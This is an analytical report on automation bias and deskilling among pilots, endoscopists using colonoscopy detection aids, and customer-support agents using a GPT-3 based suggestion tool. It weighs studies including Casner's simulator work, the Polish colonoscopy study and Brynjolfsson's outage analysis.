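### A second crew member, a warning and a sense of responsibility

Airliners carry two pilots partly so one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person helps, using much the same task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and both were responsible for watching the instruments. Pairs missed unannounced events, and followed wrong instructions, about as often as students working alone.

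This result is surprising because a second person should catch many of the events that the first one misses. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events in six. With 48 pairs, the study was big enough to detect a difference of that size. Both members of a pair must have tended to miss the same events, or one of them was hardly watching. The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Professional crews may do better because they train together and follow set routines for checking each other. In a parallel NASA study, pilots in two-person crews made these errors too, though there were no solo pilots for comparison.

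The researchers also tried three remedies with the students. They told one group to check every instruction, and they showed half of all participants the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither remedy had a significant effect. Another group learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. This group followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

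The warning may have worked better for wrong instructions because an instruction gives people a specific moment to check. When the aid gives no prompt, they have to keep watching the gauges, and a single talk before the session is unlikely to make them do that throughout. Similarly, a care assistant who has learned about automation bias might read the tablet box whenever Robin replies, but still miss a clash between medicines that Robin failed to mention.

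In the false-fire study, making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also describes its results in terms of people who perceived themselves as accountable. Feeling responsible may make people careful, or careful people may just be more likely to report feeling responsible. The false-fire study therefore gives an employer little reason to expect that holding staff accountable through a new form will make them check more.

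### From looking outside to comparing displays

Catching false messages is now a large part of a pilot's job. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) explains how this happened. Early airmail pilots followed railway lines and judged height and distance by eye. Modern pilots can read the aircraft's exact position from a screen, even in cloud. They spend much less time looking out of the window or moving the controls, and much more time checking whether the displays agree with each other and with what should be happening.

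Mosier argues that in many, and perhaps most, errors of judgement in electronic cockpits, pilots fail to notice that something doesn't fit. Her best-known example is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. Its pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where "−33" meant 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is about 800 feet a minute, so the aircraft came down roughly four times too fast and hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. The display showed the number the pilots wanted, so to catch the error they had to notice that the mode was wrong.

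To make this sort of check, a pilot needs to know where the aircraft is, what should happen next and which reading is out of place. If automation erodes that knowledge, it also makes wrong automated advice harder to catch.

### Sixteen pilots with the automation switched off

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, in NASA's Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers measured how well the pilots scanned the instruments and moved the controls, and how well they did the thinking that hand-flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising when an instrument has failed.

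For the first kind, the pilots flew an arrival with the autopilot on, then by hand with a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. They also flew it by hand on "raw data", with neither aid. All 16 had trained on raw data early in their careers, but only two still practised it even sometimes. The pilots mostly managed well. On the arrival, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet once in 48 attempts on autopilot and five times in 48 on raw data, a difference that could be due to chance.

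The largest lapse came with partial automation. When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed their target speed 12 times in 32 with the flight director and automatic throttle, but twice on raw data. Casner and colleagues saw a similar pattern in arrival speeds and suspected that the automatic throttle, or pilots' understanding of it, causes problems when the autopilot is off.

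To test the second kind of skill, the researchers took away the flight management computer, which normally stores and follows the route. The pilots had to navigate from one radio beacon to the next, at an airport unfamiliar to most of them. They all knew how to do this from their early training, but none had practised it recently.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error (of 16) |
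|---|---|
| Tune the radio to a beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot completed every task without an error. The pilots remembered how to work the radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were in the procedure. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

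The researchers then made instruments fail, and turned off the system that would normally have warned the pilots.

| Failed instrument | Mentioned a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

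Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many still made mistakes. All five who failed to cross-check the altimeter left their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who checked it. With the false airspeed readings, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

### Why the thinking suffered more than the steering

Casner explained to Inside Science that steering an aircraft is like tying shoes or riding a bicycle, because people learn it through repetition and tend to retain it. But working out where the aircraft is, or why two instruments disagree, requires a pilot to stop and think about the situation and past experience.

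An earlier study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) supports this. The researchers trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Scanning and control held up well if the pilots had learned them thoroughly, but recall of procedures and similar mental skills got much worse. US rules partly reflect this difference. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone by sight, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

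Some kinds of automation also remove more practice than others. A pilot who follows a flight director still moves the controls and sees the result at once. But the flight management computer calculates the route, follows it and retunes the equipment at each point, so the pilot can stop thinking about navigation unless they make an effort to keep track.

Many pilots don't seem to make that effort. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when they used the flight management computer, and 5% of the time when they didn't. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). With 16 pilots, the 95% intervals for these correlations are wide, at about 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.9. Casner and colleagues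 think the wandering reflects a habit of not following the automation, which lets the skill fade. But some people may be more distractible, and would have navigated badly even without years of automated flying.

The study doesn't prove that these pilots lost a skill. It had no record of how well each of them navigated earlier in their careers, and no comparison group that still navigated by radio. The two kinds of skill are also hard to compare, because there is no common scale for an error of ten knots and an error of one procedural step. But given their training and licences, the pilots could probably do all this once, and it would be odd for them to steer well but navigate poorly if they were just tired or uninterested.

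Bainbridge expected physical skills to fade along with knowledge, but these results suggest that physical skills last better than she expected. That is little reassurance about AI advisers, because a nurse or cook who uses a chatbot still does the physical work. The chatbot takes over recalling a rule, finding the right step and working out what is wrong, which are the kinds of skill that faded in the simulator.

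Steering still depends on practice. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots with very different amounts of practice and training fly a 45-minute approach and landing on raw data. Practice and training had a significant effect on their performance. The design doesn't separate recent practice from training, and pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways, such as the routes they fly. Casner and colleagues call the decline in steering "rustiness" that seldom leads to a serious error.

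### Air France 447

The accident cited most often in this debate is the loss of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012, after searchers recovered the flight recorders from the sea floor.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings no longer matched. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that does not protect the aircraft from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

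The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. Valid airspeed readings returned in less than a minute, but by then the aircraft was close to a stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. To recover, the co-pilot needed to lower the nose, but he mostly held it up. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he didn't work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the water less than three minutes after he came back.

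The co-pilots had no high-altitude training in hand-flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. That procedure relies on setting a known nose angle and engine power, which keep the aircraft safe without a speed reading. They could not have learned much of this on ordinary flights, because airliners at cruising height normally fly on autopilot, partly to keep the right distance from traffic above and below. The accident is at least as much a case of never-skilling as of deskilling, since automation had almost always handled this situation for them.

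Other causes had little to do with skill. The probes were vulnerable to ice, and other crews had already reported losing airspeed readings in cruise. The captain had left without clearly saying who would do what. The automation also gave misleading cues. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again when the co-pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to bring the warning back. The BEA also thought the flight director, which disappeared and reappeared during the emergency, may have led the crew to believe that pulling up was correct.

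Those earlier crews had kept control of their aircraft, so the loss of airspeed readings didn't make a crash inevitable. The way Casner's pilots handled a similar failure in the simulator is also some reason not to blame deskilling for everything. Fifteen of the 16 set off the stall warning, but 14 lowered the nose the first time it sounded. But they were expecting problems that day, and the Air France crew had been flying over an ocean at night.

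### Hand-flying, simulator checks and monitoring

Regulators responded to this accident and others by encouraging pilots to practise hand-flying. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert asking airlines to promote it in suitable conditions, such as light traffic and good weather. Europe's aviation safety agency gave similar advice a few months later. The FAA also adopted a rule in 2013 requiring US airlines, by 2019, to train pilots in simulators to handle stalls and to hand-fly with unreliable airspeed. The rule also added training in monitoring, which teaches the pilot who isn't flying to follow the aircraft's path and speak up when something is wrong. Airline pilots already faced regular simulator checks, about every six months in Europe.

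Haslbeck's results and the earlier research on forgetting are reasonable evidence that practising a skill maintains it. But the type of practice matters. About two-thirds of Casner's pilots flew by hand with the flight director on, at least sometimes, to stay sharp. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to maintain instrument scanning, because the flight director still shows the pilot what pitch and bank to fly. An airline could therefore report plenty of hand-flying while its pilots rarely practised the harder skill of instrument scanning.

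Practising emergencies may not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. Seven of Casner's pilots had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three failures. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a related experiment in which Casner, Geven and Williams tested airline pilots in a 747 simulator. The pilots handled emergencies well when these were presented as they were in training, but less consistently when they came as a surprise.

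PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan* reports an even bigger effect of surprise. In a simulator study by Kinney and O'Hare, no pilot crashed after an engine failure that the briefing had mentioned, but only 54.5% landed safely after one that it had not. That percentage would fit 6 of 11 pilots or 12 of 22, which are too few to make the exact figure reliable. The difference implies that announced tests in training can make pilots look better prepared than they are.

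The evidence for training pilots to monitor automation is weaker. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots follow the automation more actively, but question whether people can get much better at it, because it is hard to concentrate on a machine that seldom fails. Skitka's results also give some reason for doubt, since teaching students about automation bias didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

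Hand-flying on passenger flights also carries risk. In Casner's simulator, pilots made altitude errors on arrival in 2% of attempts on autopilot and 10% by hand. The difference could be chance, but it is in the expected direction. Because of this risk, the guidance limits practice to easy conditions. Simulators avoid the risk to passengers but are expensive, and pilots spend only a few days a year in them. Casner and colleagues write that there is good evidence that computer-based simulators, a cheaper option, can help maintain the mental skills, which are most at risk.

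Nobody seems to have shown that any of these measures reduces accidents. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that a real improvement could take many years to show up, and airlines have changed aircraft, procedures and training at the same time. Pilots are the most closely supervised profession in this area, yet in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA didn't have an adequate way of assessing their hand-flying and monitoring skills.

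### How far pilots resemble other frontline workers

Pilots have protections that most frontline workers lack. They must pass regular tests to keep their licences, and they work in pairs and follow written procedures. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of keeping a "human in the loop" partly to aviation. Employers who apply the idea to a chatbot seldom adopt the simulators and retesting as well.

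The most important difference may be that pilots have independent instruments. If one altimeter is wrong, a second can still be right. A chatbot's explanation comes from the same model as its answer, so the two can agree and both be wrong. The care assistant can check the label on the tablet box, but a restaurant worker using Patty may have no independent check.

Other differences mean that evidence from pilots may instead overstate the risks for frontline workers. Cockpit warnings are nearly always right, so pilots have little reason to doubt them. Workers with a less reliable adviser may see enough mistakes to become sceptical, as some of the Los Angeles caseworkers did. Pilots must also decide quickly when an engine catches fire, whereas a health worker can sometimes wait and ask someone. Much of the automation in Casner's study flies the aircraft instead of advising the pilot, so it may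 take away more practice than a chatbot does.

Casner's pilots had also learned to fly before they came to depend on automation. They had spent 27% of their flying time, or around 4,800 hours each, in aircraft without a flight management computer. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines reduce basic training in hand-flying, because skills last this well only when people have mastered them first. A worker who has had an AI adviser since her first shift may never have mastered the skills of her job, so they could be weaker than any these experiments measured.

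## Polish endoscopists working without AI after using it

Clinics that examine the bowel for early signs of cancer record each doctor's results, so researchers can compare the same doctors before and after an AI aid arrived. Casner and colleagues had no earlier records to compare their pilots with.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera into the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while watching a screen for polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which aren't cancer but can turn into it, and she can usually remove them during the examination. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so clinics use the rate to measure quality.

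A detection aid analyses the video during a colonoscopy. It usually puts a green box on the screen around anything that might be a polyp, as Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026) explain in *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*. The endoscopist then decides whether it is a polyp and what to do about it. The aid is therefore a form of advisory AI, though it is purely visual and has no conversation or persona. Some studies of it also test how well endoscopists perform with the aid switched off.

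### Sixty fewer patients in a thousand

The best-known study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an Olympus detection aid. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, following the schedule of a larger trial, so endoscopists couldn't save it for difficult patients.

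The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the aid arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the aid arrived, while people were getting used to it. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. They had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

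The share of colonoscopies in which endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The missed adenomas were probably mostly small. Endoscopists found 62 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 1,000 colonoscopies before the aid arrived and 63 after. But these figures are too imprecise to rule out a loss of 30 per 1,000.

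A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", which is a stronger claim than the study's design supports.

### What else changed that winter

The study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and it had no comparison centres that went without AI throughout, so other changes between autumn and winter could have lowered the detection rate. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warning against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

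Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the study's centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Endoscopists may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their inspection.

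Patients in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first (a median age of 59, compared with 62), which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men (45%, compared with 38%), which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. However, the adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

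Much of the fall also came from one centre, where the detection rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%. At the other three centres combined, it fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance. If the first centre had an unusually good autumn, part of the overall fall was a return to normal, a possibility that Budzyń and colleagues also raise.

Rao and colleagues show how much such comparisons can vary with few endoscopists. They studied an aid from the same Olympus range at a hospital in Melbourne. The detection rate rose from 29.0% to 41.9% among four endoscopists who used the aid for most procedures, but fell from 64.2% to 58.1% among two who used it every time. That fall is about the same size as the Polish one, but it happened with the aid switched on and could easily be chance.

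### Lost skill, less care or different patients

There are three main explanations for the Polish result. The endoscopists may have become worse at recognising adenomas. They may have recognised them as well as ever but searched less carefully, because they had got used to the green box. Or they may have worked just as well on patients who had fewer adenomas.

Only the first is deskilling in the strict sense. The second is a lapse of vigilance, which harms patients just as much. An endoscopist who has stopped looking hard may only need a reminder that the aid is off, whereas one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs retraining. Budzyń and colleagues refer to deskilling in their title, but they suggest something closer to a lapse of vigilance, in which endoscopists become less motivated and less focused without the aid.

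Each explanation makes different predictions, which researchers could test:

| | Lost skill | Lower vigilance | Different patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising adenomas in recorded videos | Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Time and eye movements spent searching | Little changed | Reduced | Unchanged |
| Unaided detection after the aid has gone for good | Recovers with practice | Recovers quickly | Doesn't depend on the aid |
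| Detection at similar clinics without AI | No fall | No fall | Similar fall |

A second endoscopist could also repeat some examinations straight away. If the first had become less skilled or less careful, the second would find more missed adenomas than before.

Loss of skill seems the least likely explanation. These doctors had decades of practice, and they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period. The pilots in Casner's simulator scanned their instruments fairly well after years of much heavier automation. It would be surprising if endoscopists lost a fifth of their detection rate in three months because they could no longer recognise an adenoma.

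Some experiments support the vigilance explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite one in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used an AI aid, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The expectation alone seems to have made the mammogram readers less careful. Both experiments were short, so they can't show whether the habit lasts into days when a doctor knows the aid is off. Longer studies of skill in other kinds of medical imaging are hard to find. Sánchez's October 2026 review found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on what doctors can do after exposure to AI.

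Detection rates can also fall within a day, too quickly for loss of skill to be the cause. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, found that endoscopists using AI had a detection rate of 49.9% in their first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The researchers suspect that endoscopists tire of the alerts. The six-point fall in Poland therefore doesn't necessarily mean that endoscopists there lost skill.

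The Polish endoscopists' results with AI are hard to explain if they were careless only when the aid was off. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before the aid was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. In an earlier trial, the same aid raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients had been similar and the endoscopists had been careless only on days without AI, the rate with AI should have been around 34%.

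A difference in patients between the two periods would explain both figures. If the rate in the second period would have been 22.4% anyway, a gain of a fifth from the aid would bring it to about 27%, close to what the endoscopists achieved with AI. The endoscopists could also have become less careful on all days, with the aid making up for part of the loss. The published data can't separate these two possibilities.

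### The letters and the reply

Critics also disagreed about whether a real fall would be bad. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the article, argue that endoscopists may have reallocated their skill. If a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors can spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong.

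This is a reasonable account of what could happen, but the letter is wrong to claim that the Polish study shows it "already happening". The researchers did not measure how thoroughly endoscopists exposed the bowel wall. If the endoscopists had shifted their effort to more important work, one might expect them to have found more advanced adenomas, but they found about the same number.

In another letter published alongside it, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that the damage could be greater than it looks. The Polish detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, another type of polyp that can lead to cancer. They suggest that endoscopists who use AI look for its markings instead of polyps, and so may miss growths that the software misses. They are especially concerned about trainees, who might never develop an expert's way of searching.

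Budzyń and two co-authors agreed in their reply that the effect could be larger for serrated lesions, because these take more mental effort to detect. They also described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for clinical studies to determine whether the effect is real. The reply is more cautious than the original article, whose discussion says that exposure to AI "reduced" detection.

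### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori, one of those co-authors, has since helped run a trial that found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across, which is quicker to record than an adenoma because it doesn't require a laboratory result.

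| | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the aid's removal was significantly different from its rate before.

Pedersen and colleagues note that their endoscopists had stopped using the aid completely, whereas the Polish ones still used it on other days. They suggest that deskilling may disappear once the aid is gone. A quick recovery would fit a lapse of vigilance better than a lost skill. It is also possible that the aid never did any harm, so there was nothing to recover from.

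The trial is a weak test of deskilling in experienced doctors, because the aid didn't improve their results. They may have paid little attention to it, in which case they were unlikely to lose skill by using it. The 95% interval for this group also includes a fall of about five points. The less experienced endoscopists should have improved through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss, since their colonoscopies in the last phase took place on average about 17 months after those in the first. A count of polyps over 5 mm also can't show whether endoscopists got worse at finding smaller ones.

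A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its endoscopists alternated between working with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a hospital that had installed an AI aid in half its examination rooms. According to a commentary on the study (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Over three years, their detection rate in the rooms without AI did not decline. It improved among those who had started with high rates and stayed about the same among the others.

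This is some evidence that alternating between working with and without AI doesn't in itself make endoscopists careless. But Pedersen and colleagues note that people can improve for many reasons in three years, and the study had no group that never used AI. The study shows that any harm from the AI was too small to outweigh the other changes at one hospital.

There is less evidence on trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures when working independently than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six endoscopists, so the difference may be due to the individuals rather than their training.

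*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent, which is fair. The Polish result is concerning enough to justify a better test, but neither of the larger studies that followed has confirmed it.

### The loss compared with the gain

Even if the Polish endoscopists did lose skill, patients could still be better off with the aid. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If endoscopists find adenomas in 81 more patients per 1,000 with the aid on and 60 fewer with it off, a clinic that uses the aid in at least 43% of colonoscopies finds adenomas in more patients overall (60 / (60 + 81) = 0.43).

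Budzyń and colleagues think the trials may exaggerate the gain. Endoscopists in many trials work both with and without AI, so if exposure to AI makes their unaided work worse, the aid looks better by comparison. In the extreme case, where the unaided results in the trials were already 60 per 1,000 too low, the true gain would be only 21 per 1,000, and a clinic would have to use the aid in 74% of colonoscopies to benefit. Either way, a clinic that always used the aid would benefit, and the drop in unaided performance would matter mainly when the equipment failed or an endoscopist moved to a clinic without it.

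A study of the US health service for military veterans avoids this problem because its comparison facilities did not have the aid. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the service randomly chose which facilities received it. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with the aid and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points, or 49 patients per 1,000. This figure includes any colonoscopies done with the aid off at the facilities that had it, so any deskilling there did not cancel out the benefit.

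Other studies found smaller gains or none. In a German trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, highly experienced endoscopists did no better with AI. The extra adenomas found with AI are mostly tiny. In another trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas with AI as without it. No randomised trial has yet shown that using AI prevents cancers or deaths. The extra growths endoscopists find with AI, and those they miss when they later work without it, may therefore be mostly small, and many would never have caused harm.

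Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raise the more serious possibility that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In the Japanese data, endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in matched groups of 2,356 patients each. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answers that the numbers are small and that an endoscopist would be unlikely to overlook these cancers, which averaged about 2 cm across. The group thinks it more likely that the patients differed in ways the matching missed. That is plausible, but only a randomized trial can rule out distraction.

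The US veterans' service could have tested deskilling unusually well by switching the aid off on random days at the 42 facilities and comparing endoscopists' unaided work there with that of colleagues who had never used AI. That comparison group is disappearing because the service has since bought the aid for all its facilities. It could still switch the aid off on random days and compare the results with each endoscopist's earlier record, but it would have to adjust for changes in patients, as the Polish researchers did.

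## Customer-support agents: whether AI suggestions teach

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support agents who used an AI adviser at a large American company that sells business software. Technical faults sometimes shut the adviser off, and the researchers used these outages to test whether agents had learned from it or only relied on it. Agents got through chats faster during outages than they had before the tool was introduced. This is the strongest field evidence against a general claim that AI advice erodes skill, and it contrasts with the Polish colonoscopy result.

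### A tool trained on the best agents

The agents, most of whom work in the Philippines, use online chat to answer technical questions from owners of small US businesses. A chat takes about 40 minutes, largely because the agent must work out what is wrong. A software supplier built the tool on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. During a chat, it suggests replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent sees these, and she can use, edit or ignore them. If the tool has too little training data on a topic, it suggests nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't mention a name or character for the tool.

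In August 2020 the company began a pilot with about 50 agents and gave the tool to a randomly chosen half. The main rollout followed that autumn and winter. It was slow because the budget was limited and every agent first had to attend a three-hour training session, which only two people could lead. Managers also put members of the same team into different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. In October 2020 about 5% of an average team had the tool, and by January 2021 about 70% did. The researchers could therefore compare how agents' results changed when they got the tool with the results of colleagues still waiting for it. Their data cover three million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 had the tool at some point.

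Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve at all. Agents in their first month gained the most, and those with more than a year's experience gained almost nothing. Managers chose who got the tool first, so some of the average gain could reflect their choices. But the 22 agents who received it at random in the pilot also improved, by about 10%. (The researchers no longer knew who had been in the pilot's control group, so they compared these 22 with other agents who didn't yet have the tool.)

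New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. The first group had suggestions on the screen the whole time, so their faster improvement may not mean they learned faster. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that, in general, workplace data show people using skills they already have, not whether they are forming new ones.

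### What agents did during outages

Outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. Some affected only agents who logged in after a crash, and others affected one server but not another. The researchers used the supplier's records to identify periods when a significant fraction of chats had no suggestions. They then compared chat lengths in those periods with chat lengths before agents had the tool.

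Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that chats during outages were 15% to 25% shorter than before agents had the tool. Agents who lost their suggestions after one month worked at close to their old speed, but those who lost them after three months worked faster. If agents had only been copying the tool, they should have returned to their old speed during an outage, however long they had used it.

How closely agents had followed the advice also seemed to matter. The researchers divided agents into thirds by the share of suggestions they used in their first month. The top third became much faster during outages, but the researchers found no such improvement in the bottom third. They argue that agents have to try an unfamiliar suggestion, such as pausing to recap the problem, to find out how customers respond to it.

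The paper's appendix lists the estimated change in minutes per chat, compared with the week before an agent got the tool, for each of the first 12 weeks after she got it. The table shows averages of these estimates. The average chat lasted 42 minutes.

| Weeks since getting the tool | Tool working | Outage, all agents | Outage, agents who used the most suggestions | Outage, agents who used the fewest |
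|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −4.4 | −1.6 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| 6–12 | −3.8 | −5.5 | −6.4 | −3.0 |

(The +7.0 leaves out two weeks that have no estimate.)

### Reasons to doubt that the outages show learning

In weeks 6 to 12, agents seem to have been faster without suggestions than with them. Learning could explain why they kept their gain when the tool failed, but it doesn't easily explain why the gain grew. Perhaps reading suggestions slowed them down, but more likely the chats during outages were different from other chats, or the result is due to chance. The paper's sample sizes imply that fewer than about 20,000 of the 1.2 million chats by agents with the tool took place during a large outage, so a few outages on unusual days could affect the averages a lot. The gains also didn't grow steadily. They were mostly largest in weeks 6 to 9 and had shrunk to two or three minutes by weeks 11 and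 12.

An outage should hardly have affected the agents who used the fewest suggestions, yet their chats were seven minutes longer than before in early outages and three minutes shorter in later ones. That swing is bigger than the one among the agents who used the most. Losing suggestions that the low-use group rarely used can't explain it, so it probably reflects how much the chats themselves varied. Each weekly estimate for this group has a margin of error of about six minutes or more, so the contrast between the two groups is weak evidence that following advice teaches. Agents who take up new suggestions quickly may also be people who learn quickly anyway.

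Agents may also have been improving before they had the tool. In the outage analysis, their chats got about two minutes shorter between ten weeks and one week before they received it. If that improvement had continued, it would account for roughly two-fifths of the later gain during outages, and for more than half of the gain among agents who used the most suggestions. The analysis of chats with the tool working uses the same pre-tool chats but finds almost no trend in them. The size of the outage effect therefore seems to depend on the statistical method used to separate the tool's influence from ordinary improvement.

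The researchers could measure only speed, because the company didn't record whether each chat solved the problem. According to the paper, the best agents often spend longer asking questions at the start. An agent who loses access to the AI's suggestions might finish sooner because she skips those questions.

Nobody withdrew the tool for weeks or months, so the outages can't show how long any learning lasts. The agents also had plenty of practice without help, because even when the tool was working, 30% to 40% of chats typically had no suggestions, and agents used only 38% of the suggestions they received. A tool that wrote nearly every reply might affect skill differently.

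The analysis is even less informative about never-skilling because it compares agents with their own work from before they had the tool, and agents who had it from their first day have no such work. The researchers could have compared these agents during outages with equally experienced colleagues who had never had the tool, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

Even with these doubts, the outages are better evidence that agents didn't lose skill than that they learned. If the tool had made agents worse at their jobs, they should have been slower during outages than before they had it. On average they were no slower, even allowing for the earlier trend.

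### The best agents, and everyone's wording

The most skilled agents resolved a slightly smaller share of problems with the tool, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Yet they used its suggestions more over time, as other agents did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool may distract these agents, or lead them to send an adequate reply when they could have thought of a better one. The second would be a mild form of over-reliance.

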